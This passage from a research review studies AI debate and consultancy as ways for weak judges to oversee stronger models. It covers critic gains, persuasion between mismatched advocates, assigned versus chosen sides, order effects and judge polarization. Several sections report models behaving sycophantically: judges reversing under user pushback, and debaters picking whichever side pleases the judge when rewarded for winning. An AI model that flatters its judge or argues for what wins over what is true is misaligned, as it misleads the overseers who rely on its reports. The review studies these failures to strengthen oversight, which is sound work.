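where *T* is how many solutions of that type the judge labelled correctly, *F* is how many others it wrongly gave the same label, and *M* is how many of that type it missed. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge approves all of them. Its accuracy is 70 per cent. Its F1 is 140/170, or 0.82, for correct solutions and zero for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.41.

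The table shows the gain from adding the critic and how often the judge had done its own checking in a sample of its correct verdicts.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (points of macro-F1) | Judge checked, in consultancy | Judge checked, in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
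| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. The share of incorrect solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

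*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) gives an example of each outcome. In the successful case, a program had to build a tree of *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. The program assumed that this was possible whenever *s* was at least *n*. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1, which comes from a tree where all the other nodes hang directly from the root. The root's subtree then has *n* nodes, and each of the other *n* − 1 subtrees has one. With three nodes the minimum is 5, so the program was wrong to accept a sum of 3. The judge worked through this case and rejected the program, which it had approved without a critic.

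In the other case, a critic correctly objected that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge wrote out a table of checks that included special handling of zero, which the program did not contain, and confidently dismissed the objection.

Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The two conditions also failed in the same pairings, so the experiment can't show which matters more, and both may just reflect how capable the models are. The size of the gain also depends on the judge's prompt. With a simpler prompt, the larger Qwen pairing gained 7.3 points instead of 14.0, because the judge did better in consultancy.

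Debate also seems to have beaten the unaided judge in the three successful pairings, since the critic was better than that judge and the judges who read its criticism scored within 3 points of the critic. The researchers could therefore have got nearly the same labels by asking the critic alone. The reason for having a judge is that the critic may be untrustworthy, but in this experiment nobody told the critic to defend a view it thought was wrong.

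Removing the later speeches made no measurable difference. In the successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict in 94 to 99 per cent of cases whether or not they saw the rebuttals. But the critic's first message already replies to the proposer's solution, whereas two debaters who write their opening speeches at the same time can't reply to each other until later. The result therefore suggests that judges may need only one good reply, rather than none.

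If that also holds for debates with assigned sides, shorter debates would reduce the risk of escalation with little downside, because debaters would have less time to grow more confident of winning.

### When one advocate is better than the other

Most of these experiments used debaters of equal strength. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) set stronger advocates against weaker ones in simulated court cases. The cases were 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the human judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for assigned sides, and 20 AI judges decided the cases. The judges were based on various models, most of which were run with both more and less reasoning.

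Each advocate argued for a randomly chosen side, so each should win about half the time if the quality of advocacy has no effect on the judge. The stronger advocate won between 58 and 71 per cent of the time on average, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63 and just over 90 per cent of the time.

These are not error rates, because the cases have no agreed right answer. An advocate can also win fairly, by raising a better point. To test whether the content of the arguments matters, Suttle and Lillis gave one advocate a summary of the arguments from the real case and had it argue against the same model without the summary. The advocate with the summary won more often in all eight comparisons, but by small margins. Content therefore made some difference, though it's unclear how much of the stronger advocates' success it explains.

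Suttle and Lillis also tested unopposed advocacy. A judge decided a case from the facts alone, then decided it again after reading an argument for the side it had rejected. Gemini 3.1 Pro with more reasoning reversed 7 per cent of its decisions, and Qwen3-32B with reasoning reversed 93 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reversed 11 per cent when it saw only the argument but 55 per cent when the argument came as a user's reply to its earlier answer, which looks like sycophancy. A judge hearing two opposing advocates has no single user to agree with.

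However, a judge that seems hard to sway may still be a bad judge. When GPT-5-nano, a small model, did little reasoning, the stronger of two opposing advocates won only about 59 per cent of the time, but an unopposed argument reversed 82 per cent of the model's decisions. When Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of two opposing arguments, it changed its verdict in 58 per cent of trials. It apparently couldn't tell which argument was better, so the two arguments offset each other and the verdict was close to random.

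Swapping the order changed some verdicts for every judge, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro changed 11 per cent of its verdicts. Using two copies of one model as the advocates doesn't prevent this. Experimenters can deal with it by having every debate judged in both orders and treating the question as undecided when the verdicts differ.

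## Assigned sides compared with chosen sides

Most of the debaters described so far could not choose which answer they defended. Letting them choose might help, because a capable model will usually pick the right answer and then has no need to argue for something it thinks is false. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate and consultancy with both assigned and chosen answers, using models that are now several generations old.

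### Assigned sides on nine tasks

Kenton and colleagues took 128 questions from each of nine tasks and reduced every question to two possible answers. In three tasks, only the debaters could read a source text. In five others, which included school mathematics, formal logic and common misconceptions, nobody had extra information. The last task used questions with pictures that everyone could see. In the main experiments, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote all the speeches, over three rounds of up to 150 words each. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models: Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B.

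With assigned sides, debate beat consultancy on every task, but whether it beat a judge answering alone depended on the judge and the task. When the text was hidden from the judges, debate helped all of them except Gemma 7B, though all four did better still when they could read the text themselves. On the five tasks with nothing hidden, GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no measurable gain, and Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse than alone. Gemma 7B may have been too weak to follow the debates, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had little to learn from debaters that were copies of itself.

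In a separate comparison of debaters of different strengths, every debater was more persuasive with correct answers than with wrong ones. Stronger debaters made the judge slightly more accurate when the text was hidden, but hardly more accurate when it was visible.

Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, as judge, gave the wrong verdict. Twelve were about formal logic, and in 11 of those the judge made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. The other 12 were about common misconceptions. In six of these, the question was ambiguous and the debater with the wrong answer won by finding a reading that supported it. Assigning sides probably contributes to this kind of error, since a model answering freely has less reason to look for an unusual reading.

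### Letting the model's own answer decide the side

Kenton and colleagues studied chosen sides using transcripts they already had, without running new debates. They first asked Gemini 1.5 Pro each question directly. Their open consultancies are the ones in which the consultant happened to be defending Gemini's direct answer. For open debate, they kept the existing debates and labelled the debater with that answer the protagonist.

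Gemini's own answer was right on 88 per cent of the questions with hidden text, 84 per cent of those with nothing hidden and 71 per cent of those with pictures. A debater that can choose its side is usually right simply because the model has enough knowledge of the subject to answer correctly when asked directly.

Verdicts in open consultancy and open debate differed most when Gemini's own answer was wrong. In open consultancy, judges sided with the consultant about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they sided with a wrong protagonist much less often, but they also rejected more protagonists who were right. When the text was hidden, judges were more accurate overall in open consultancy than in open debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well in both, and the weaker judges did better in consultancy.

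A model could learn very different things from verdicts on assigned sides and verdicts on chosen sides, even if both are equally accurate. The table uses invented figures for 100 questions, and the model chooses the right answer on 84 of them.

| | Right choices the judge accepts | Wrong choices the judge accepts | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open consultancy | 75 of 84 (89%) | 14 of 16 (88%) | 77 |
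| Open debate | 67 of 84 (80%) | 6 of 16 (38%) | 77 |

If the judge's acceptance is the training reward, the consultant earns it almost as often for wrong answers as for right ones, so it has hardly any incentive to correct its mistakes. The protagonist earns it more than twice as often for right answers as for wrong ones.

The first release of these results made open consultancy look worse than it was. Roger, who had proposed open consultancy, questioned the numbers, and Kenton and colleagues then found that they had sorted the consultancies by the weak judge's answers instead of the consultant's. In the corrected results, weak judges were about as accurate as the strong model answering alone, which suggests that the judges mostly agreed with it. Roger thinks of open consultancy as a way to find out what a model believes, so it can't catch the model's mistakes.

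None of this shows how assignment affects the debaters. Every debater had instructions to defend an assigned answer, including those that Kenton and colleagues later counted as having chosen their answers, and no judge knew which answer Gemini preferred. Open debate is about as accurate as assigned debate because the two share almost all their transcripts.

### When the model is sincerely wrong

Judges made more mistakes with consultants who chose a wrong answer than with consultants who were assigned one. Kenton and colleagues suspect this is because the questions a strong model gets wrong are harder than average, whereas random assignment puts wrong answers on easy and hard questions alike. A weak judge is less likely to spot a mistake on a hard question. Consultancy experiments that assign wrong answers may therefore underestimate how often judges would accept a real system's mistakes.

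An opponent helps, but two copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the model has misread the story and believes that Ilse sold her boat out of fear. Bob then defends an answer he believes, while Alice has to defend the right answer, which she thinks is wrong. If debaters are more persuasive when they believe what they are saying, the right answer gets the weaker advocate on the questions where the judge most needs a strong one.

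### Choosing a side to suit the judge

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) studied how models choose a side and how well they then argue for it. They used 145 questions without an agreed right answer, mostly moral dilemmas. One was whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military is likely to use for mass destruction.

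Researchers recorded the beliefs of four models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash), then asked each one which side it wanted to defend. The request described a judge whose character conflicted with the model's belief. For instance, a model that put duty above retribution might face a vindictive judge who favored vigilante justice.

All four models often switched to the side that suited the judge, but they rarely departed from their own beliefs when the request didn't mention the judge's character. The two OpenAI models switched more often when they expected an opponent, while the other two did so more often when they expected to argue alone.

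Carro and colleagues describe this as sycophancy, but the models were also following instructions. Carro and colleagues told them that their goal was to convince the judge and win, and picking the easier side is a sensible way to do that. Kenton and colleagues asked Gemini only for the answer, without mentioning persuasion, and it was mostly right. So how well a model's choice of side reflects its beliefs depends on how the experimenter words the question. Developers who let a model pick its side and reward it for winning may teach it to pick whichever side the judge already believes.

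### Whether belief makes a debater more persuasive

The models then debated each other with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge. Carro and colleagues told the judge to be objective, and it never played the characters the debaters had read about. When both debaters wrote at the same time, each model argued both sides of every question against each of the others.

The strongest debater was o3, which won 61 per cent of its debates against Claude Sonnet 4 and 80 per cent against Gemini 2.0 Flash. All four models were more persuasive on the side they believed, but by different amounts. When speakers took turns, Claude Sonnet 4 was about as persuasive as o3 on sides it believed, but its persuasiveness fell much more when it had to argue against its belief. The gap was fairly small for both o3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the weaker debaters, so it doesn't simply shrink as debaters get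 better.

Consultants, too, won more often on the side they believed, whether they chose that side or Carro and colleagues assigned it. This suggests that assignment handicaps a model mainly when the assigned side conflicts with its belief.

But the sides themselves, rather than the debaters' beliefs, may explain the difference. The judge tended to pick the same side of a question whoever defended it. In the simultaneous debates, an average of 84.5 per cent of its verdicts on a question favoured the same side. The four debaters also seem to have held similar views on most of the dilemmas, and the judge probably shared many of them. One dilemma was whether a judge should take a large bribe to let a guilty defendant go, and any debater would struggle to defend taking the money, whatever it believed. To isolate the effect of belief, an experimenter would need to find questions on which two models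 disagree and have both defend the same side in front of the same judge.

The ratings of argument quality fit this alternative explanation. GPT-5-chat, another OpenAI model, compared a model's arguments for its own belief with the same model's arguments against it, without being told which were which. It tended to rate the arguments against the model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Those arguments were also slightly more likely to attack the opponent. Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing against a belief takes more effort, as lying does for people, and so produces more elaborate arguments. An unpopular side may also simply need more evidence and rebuttal.

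Models won more often with the arguments that GPT-5-chat rated lower, so argument quality can't easily explain their wins. A judge who rewards well-made arguments could favour the side that neither debater believes.

### Who gets the last word

Each of the six pairings of models had 290 debates in which the speakers took turns. If the order made no difference, the second speaker would win about 145 of them, and rarely more than 162. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won far more often than chance can explain. The exception was o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, where o3 won 76 per cent of the debates, so the order could change fewer results.

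Part of this advantage may come from the side each model argued rather than the speaking order. The first speaker always picked its side, often to suit a character the real judge didn't play. The second speaker got the remaining side, which would often have been the one both models believed and the judge preferred. Carro and colleagues had each model open once, but this doesn't solve the problem if each model picks the same side when it opens.

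Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between debates with simultaneous speeches and debates with turns, but the last speaker could still have an advantage. For example, the correct side might win 75 per cent of simultaneous debates and, when debaters take turns, 85 per cent if it speaks last and 65 per cent if it speaks first. Accuracy with a random order would still be 75 per cent, even though the verdict would depend on the order in one debate in five. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Kenton named having the last word as one of the "inconsequential features" that can affect models.

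Speaking order needs more care when one debater, the protagonist, has chosen its side. If the protagonist always speaks first, any advantage from speaking last works against its answer, which is usually right.

### Telling a debater what to believe

In *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, Bilgin, Sami and colleagues (2025) varied what the arguer believed but kept its side the same. They wrote a belief into each agent's prompt, with a strength from 1 to 5. In 46 cases from professional ethics, one agent spent four rounds trying to talk a second agent out of a view held at strength 5. The persuader always argued for the side that had won when people argued the same case. In its prompt, the researchers told it to believe that side, told it to believe the opposite, or left its belief open.

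With all three models (Llama 3.3, Phi-4 and GPT-4o-mini), persuaders with a strong belief in their own case weakened the other agent's view more than those with a weak belief. Persuaders with a strong belief in the opposite view were less effective than those with a weak belief in it, except with Phi-4, where they were slightly more effective. Persuaders with no stated belief followed no clear pattern. With Llama 3.3, they did worse than persuaders with a weak belief on either side, which is hard to explain if belief is what makes an argument convincing.

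A belief stated in a prompt also differs from the beliefs that Carro and colleagues tried to measure. An agent told to believe one thing and argue for another has conflicting instructions, and that alone might make it argue badly. Still, the result gives experimenters a reason to check their prompts. If Bob is told to believe the fear answer as well as defend it, he may become more persuasive without better evidence. Giving Alice the matching instruction would at least treat both sides equally.

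### The case for assigning sides and the case against

Assigning sides guarantees that the judge hears both sides. *Open consultancy* argues that developers can let even a scheming AI choose its side, as long as they train it to be as convincing as possible. Khan, who led the work on more persuasive debaters, objects that judges with only one adviser will struggle to tell truth from lies. An adviser could argue plausibly that √3 is rational or that it is irrational, and the judge might accept either argument. In a debate, the judge sees both arguments and can choose only one. The Gemini results support Khan, because judges in open consultancy accepted right and wrong choices about equally often.

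Random assignment also gives experimenters enough wrong answers to study. If consultants choose which answer to argue for and are right 84 per cent of the time, only 16 questions in 100 test whether the judge can reject a wrong answer. An experimenter would need more than 300 questions to collect 50 such cases, compared with 100 under random assignment.

The main objection to assigned sides is that one debater may have to argue for something it thinks is false. Letting one debater choose doesn't solve this, because with two answers and a guaranteed opponent, someone still has to defend the wrong one. Two copies of a model with the same belief can both be sincere only if both may choose the same answer. The 2018 proposal allowed this, and Kenton and colleagues suggest testing it. But copies of one model would usually agree, and then neither would challenge the mistakes they share. Critics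 that decide for themselves whether to object have the same weakness.

Assigned debate also differs from how people would probably use such a system. They would normally ask the model for an answer and then check it, and the model's choice is evidence in itself. Suppose the judge knows that the model chooses correctly 84 per cent of the time. Before the debate, the odds in favour of its answer are 84 to 16, or 5.25 to 1. If the debate then favours the other answer by 1.5 to 1, the odds become

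5.25 / 1.5 = 3.5

which is a probability of about 78 per cent, so the judge should still accept the model's answer. Kenton and colleagues' judges couldn't make this adjustment because they didn't know which answer Gemini preferred, and this may be partly why they rejected so many right ones. The same information would also make wrong answers harder to overturn, since the debate would have to favour the other side by more than 5.25 to 1. It could be badly misleading on hard questions, where the model is right less often than its average suggests.

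A reasonable compromise is to ask one model for its answer, without mentioning the judge, and assign the other model to argue against that answer. The judge could then learn how often the first model is right on questions of similar difficulty.

### Arguing both sides in turn

Each debater could also defend both answers. Carro and colleagues had their models do this, but in separate conversations and only to cancel out the advantage of an easier side. The copy arguing for one side had no access to the other copy's conversation, so the swap couldn't reduce its commitment to that side.

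For that, the same debater would have to argue both sides in one conversation. There is some indirect evidence that this would help. Prasad and Nguyen's debaters raised their bets much less when they also had to consider why the opponent might win. In Gamba and colleagues' experiment, people who argued against their own view moved toward the opposite one. If each speech pulls a debater toward the side it supports, the effects of two opposite speeches might roughly cancel out. The transcript would also show both speeches under the debater's own name, so any pressure to stand by earlier statements would no longer favour one answer.

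The two speeches might not cancel out exactly, because the more recent one could have more influence. An experimenter could have some copies of Bob argue for fear and then for the debt, others argue in the reverse order, and others argue only one side. The experimenter could then ask every copy why Ilse sold the boat, and the answers would show whether arguing both sides leaves a debater closer to its original belief than arguing one side does.

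## Judges who already hold a view

Suppose the judge of Alice and Bob's debate already believes that people who sell a boat after a storm do so out of fear. Bob gives the judge new reasons for the fear answer, and Alice gives reasons for the debt answer. The judge may accept Bob's reasons readily, search Alice's for faults, and finish more certain of the wrong answer than before. A lone consultant arguing for the debt answer would not have this effect as easily, because the judge would hear no new reasons for the fear answer.

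Biased assimilation is psychologists' term for accepting information that fits one's view and dismissing information that doesn't. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper argued that it can drive people with opposite views further apart when they read the same mixed evidence. Experiments have since found biased assimilation among liberals and conservatives in the United States, according to *Adherence to Misinformation on Social Media Through Socio-Cognitive and Group-Based Processes* (2022).

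A small calculation shows how this could happen in a debate. One judge starts 70 per cent sure of fear and another starts 70 per cent sure of the debt. Bob's and Alice's cases are equally good, and each favours its own side by 3 to 1. A fair reader would let them cancel out and stay at 70 per cent. But suppose each judge gives an unwelcome case only half its proper weight, 1.5 to 1. The first judge's odds of fear become

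(7/3) × 3 / 1.5 ≈ 4.67

which is a probability of 82 per cent. By the same reasoning, the second judge ends up 82 per cent sure of the debt.

Suppose Alice's case is much better and favours the debt by 12 to 1. The first judge halves it to 6 to 1, and the odds of fear fall to (7/3) × 3 / 6, a probability of about 54 per cent. This judge still reaches the wrong verdict, since a fair reader would have dropped to 37 per cent, but both judges have moved toward the truth. Biased readers therefore move apart only if their bias is strong compared with the difference in quality between the two cases.

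Later research has also narrowed the 1979 claim. *Biased processing and opinion polarization* (2022) describes an experiment on arguments about energy in which some people became more extreme and others more moderate. In the model fitted to the data, people switch sharply from moderating to polarizing once their bias passes a certain strength, which may differ by topic. Because these opposite changes can cancel out in an average, an experimenter who wants to know whether debates entrench judges has to look separately at judges who start with different beliefs.

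### People with opposing views on COVID-19

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) surveyed 650 people in the United States and selected 34 judges with mainstream scientific views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. They judged whether specific claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. Experts had already checked the 121 claims against journal articles.

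GPT-4o wrote all the arguments over three rounds and could cite both reliable and unreliable web pages. The judges could question it but could not consult the sources themselves. They gave an answer and a confidence rating before and after each session. Together they completed 448 debates and 448 consultancies. As in earlier studies, the consultant argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

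| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Debate's advantage afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points (not significant) |

Both groups gained about 7 points from debate. Debate's advantage over consultancy, shown in the last column, is three times as large for mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate and the sceptics more accurate.

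Mainstream judges seem to have trusted the consultant more than sceptics did. When they started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, mainstream judges changed their answer in 46 of 76 sessions (61 per cent), compared with 25 of 64 (39 per cent) for sceptics. People who distrust official advice might also distrust an AI adviser, although Rahman and colleagues did not test this. The difference between the groups could also be partly chance, because the test of whether debate's advantage depended on the judge's beliefs was inconclusive (*p* = 0.13).

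The 10-point advantage may be somewhat overstated. The judges did the consultancies first, and the researchers then invited back 51 of the 68 for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges started only about 2 points more accurate, so they probably didn't know much more about COVID-19. But they may have been better at weighing arguments, and they had already practised in the consultancies.

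The study is also a fairly weak test of entrenchment. Mainstream and sceptical judges were about equally accurate before the debates, so a judge's general view of the pandemic gave little indication of how they would answer a particular question. Their confidence in their first answer is more informative. When that answer was wrong, judges corrected it in 62 per cent of debates if their confidence was below 40 out of 100, but in only 33 per cent if it was above 70. In consultancies, which have no opponent, judges who were wrong with confidence above 70 corrected themselves 42 per cent of the time. The difference from debate could be chance, but an opponent did not clearly help judges correct the mistakes they were surest of.

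Debate did make the judges' confidence a better guide to their accuracy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Judges' scores improved from 0.272 to 0.231 in debates but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 in consultancies. After a consultancy, judges would have scored better by saying 50 per cent every time.

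The published version of the study also covers claims about climate change. Rahman and colleagues report that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two topics. The advantage on COVID-19 claims was 10 points, so the advantage on climate claims was presumably closer to 4.

### People with mistaken beliefs about technology

Carro and colleagues (2026) wrote ten questions on each of ten scientific and technological topics, choosing questions on which a judge's general belief does suggest an answer. On supersonic aircraft, for instance, they first asked judges whether such aircraft exist. They then asked whether the United States restricted an existing market in the 1970s by banning supersonic passenger flights, or only funded research and gave up. People who think nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will tend to choose the second answer, which is wrong.

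Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each question for three rounds, with up to 100 words per speech. The judges were paid online participants with no special knowledge of the topics, and each read only one debate. Of the 92 judges, 47 held the true general belief and 45 held the false one.

Accuracy on the specific questions rose from 41.3 per cent before the debate to 57.6 per cent after it. The debate led 19 judges from a wrong answer to a right one and only 4 from a right answer to a wrong one. Among 80 other judges who talked to a consultant, 16 corrected a mistake and 18 gave up a right answer, so accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. Yet these judges' average confidence rose from 57 to 73, more than that of the debate judges (58 to 68).

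Among judges who started with a wrong answer, 13 of 36 with the false general belief corrected it (36 per cent), compared with 6 of 18 with the true belief (33 per cent). If biased assimilation had been strong, judges with the false belief should have been harder to correct. But these numbers are small, and Carro and colleagues had deliberately picked unfamiliar topics on which people would not hold strong beliefs. Someone who has argued about vaccines for years may respond differently from someone who has never thought about supersonic aircraft.

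Debate undid much of the harm from the false belief, but it did not reliably teach judges the answer. Accuracy among judges with the false belief rose from 20.0 to 44.4 per cent, still slightly worse than a coin toss. Accuracy across all 92 judges was 57.6 per cent, with a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the range includes 50 per cent.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate changes the general belief or only the answer to the question debated. Another 89 judges read a debate about one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4 per cent of the time, compared with 50.6 per cent on the first question before the debate. The 58.4 per cent is not significantly better than guessing, so it is at most weak evidence that some judges had revised the general belief.

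### Model judges with a belief in the prompt

Before reading any debates, the five commercial language models that Carro and colleagues tested already answered 85 to 93 per cent of the questions correctly. Reading debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. It appeared to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though that result narrowly missed statistical significance. The other three models' accuracy did not change measurably.

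Few of these judges started out wrong, so Carro and colleagues then wrote a general belief into the judge's prompt, sometimes the true one and sometimes the false one. The table shows accuracy before and after the debate.

| Judge | True belief in the prompt | False belief in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
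| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |

GPT-5.2 judges polarized strongly in response to the same debates. Those that started with a true belief became more accurate and those that started with a false one became less accurate, so the accuracy gap between them grew from 70 to 94 points. This differs from group polarization because the judges had not talked to one another.

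Claude Sonnet 4 moved in the same directions, but each shift in the table is small enough to be due to chance. The pattern was clearer when Claude answered a different question on the same topic after the debate. Its accuracy then rose by 7.6 points with a true belief and fell by 9.1 with a false one. Carro and colleagues saw the pattern again in seven experiments with panels of judges, where each judge gave a verdict before discussing it with the others. Most of the panels were made up entirely of copies of Claude.

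The debates did affect Claude, but its overall accuracy hardly changed (from 52.3 to 50.8 per cent) because the two shifts cancelled out. Consultancy had the opposite effect and brought the two groups closer together. Claude's accuracy fell from 92 to 75 per cent when it held a true belief and rose from 11 to 21 per cent when it held a false one, probably because it often deferred to the consultant regardless of what its prompt told it to believe.

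Some models did not polarize. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro became more accurate whichever belief they held, and Gemini 3 Flash barely changed. Developers would have to test the particular model they use as a judge.

### Does an instructed belief work like a real one?

The judge's prompt included the belief and an instruction to "respond authentically from this perspective throughout all interactions." Before the verdict, the model also had to consider that belief and set aside its general knowledge, though it could change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that these instructions may conflict and that some of the results may reflect how models follow instructions.

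Role-playing could produce this polarization simply because the debate helps judges work out what their characters would answer. A model playing someone who thinks supersonic aircraft don't exist has to decide what that person would say about US policy in the 1970s. In one debate, the debater defending the false answer argued that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist. The judge can learn from this argument which answer fits its role, even if it isn't convinced that the answer is true. A judge with the true belief gets similar help from the other debater. Both would then answer more consistently with their roles after the debate, as GPT-5.2 did.

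The judge's prompt also included the answer the judge had given before the debate. Gemma 3 12B was much less likely to change an answer when it could see that the answer was its own, and the same effect may have made these judges less likely to change theirs.

For comparison, each model also got some questions wrong when the prompt gave it no belief. The percentages that Carro and colleagues report imply the following counts for how often a debate corrected these mistakes.

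| Judge | Own mistakes corrected | Wrong answers corrected with a false belief in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 13 of 30 (43%) | 6 of 165 (4%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 13 of 172 (8%) |
| GPT-4o | 8 of 27 (30%) | 42 of 163 (26%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 14 (43%) | 12 of 186 (6%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 of 16 (63%) | 40 of 191 (21%) |

All five models gave up their own mistakes more readily than mistakes that matched a belief they were instructed to hold, though for GPT-4o the difference is slight. The human judges with a false belief corrected 36 per cent of their wrong answers, which is much closer to the figures in the middle column. The comparison is rough because the models made few mistakes of their own, and each debate counts twice, once for each order of the speeches. Some of those mistakes may have been little more than guesses, which are easy to give up. Still,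 an instructed belief seems a poor substitute for a sincere error, and GPT-5.2's polarization may reflect role-play more than how it would judge if it were really mistaken.

Rahman and colleagues' model judges point the same way. For each human judge, they gave GPT-4o a matching persona that included the person's age, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. After debates, the judges with personas were right up to 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with 70.1 per cent for the people they were imitating. They gave the same verdict as their human counterpart in 66.1 per cent of cases, while GPT-4o without a persona did so in 67.9 per cent. Two judges with those accuracies who made their mistakes independently would agree about 61 per cent of the time anyway:

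0.785 × 0.701 + 0.215 × 0.299 ≈ 0.61

So the personas made the model more accurate but didn't bring its verdicts after debates closer to the person's. In consultancies, they raised agreement with the person from 52.2 to 64.7 per cent.

Carro and colleagues also tried to change models' beliefs more directly. They adjusted the internal activity of three small open models to keep it close to that of a chosen persona, such as someone with a lifelong fear of flying. On its own, this hardly worked for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, which still chose the true answer in almost two thirds of cases when they were supposed to believe the false one. It did shift Gemma 3 4B's answers, but it also made that model less accurate when the persona was meant to hold true beliefs.

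As judges, the small models favoured whichever argument came first. When the prompt included no belief, Llama was right 83 per cent of the time if the correct side came first and 42 per cent if it came second. This effect is so large that it is hard to tell how the models' beliefs affected their judgments.

A more realistic test would give a model a false belief through training. Developers could train one copy on many documents that treat the false belief as fact, leave another copy unchanged, and have both judge the same debates without mentioning any belief. They could also check whether debate corrects a model's confident mistakes less often than its hesitant ones, as it did for Rahman and colleagues' human judges.

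### Judges who know what the system answered

A judge's prior view may come from the AI system itself. People who check a model's answer to their question already know what it said, and they usually know that the model tends to be right. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues studied how this knowledge affects the checking. Confirmation bias is broader than biased assimilation, since it also includes looking for evidence that supports what one already believes.

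The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. The questions covered surgery, two areas of law, and translation from Lojban, an artificial language, and each had two possible answers. Participants first gave a probability for each answer, then read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always correct. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a final probability. Half of them also got a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

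GPT-4 was right on 75 per cent of the questions. After their research, participants were right on 74 per cent without the list and 73 per cent with it, so they would have done about as well by always accepting GPT-4's answer. Reading the answer made them more confident in it, and their own research then made them more confident still. This happened even when GPT-4 was wrong, although the increase was smaller than when it was right. One participant wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided."

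It can be reasonable to grow more confident in an answer after failing to find anything against it. Suppose that research exposes a wrong answer 40 per cent of the time and never contradicts a right one. Someone who starts at 75 per cent and finds nothing wrong should move to

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6) ≈ 0.83

But that person's confidence drops to zero in the 40 per cent of cases where research exposes the mistake, so their average confidence across all wrong answers is 0.6 × 0.83, or 50 per cent, well below where it started. In general, someone who weighs evidence correctly should on average lose confidence in wrong answers, but these participants became more confident in theirs.

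That fits confirmation bias, but there are other explanations. GPT-4 got only 12 of the questions wrong, and on difficult legal or medical questions a lay reader may mostly find material that seems to support the wrong answer. Recchia and colleagues also had no group that researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answer, so they can't separate the effect of seeing it from that of misleading search results. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39 per cent of its suggested research questions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

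The main experiment did not include debate. In a smaller preliminary one, 192 people chatted with GPT-3.5 before answering, and half also saw a short argument for each side. Those who saw the arguments were right 73 per cent of the time, and the others 69 per cent. The model alone scored 75 per cent. Recchia and colleagues caution that their results apply to the simple methods they tested and are weak evidence about scalable oversight in general.

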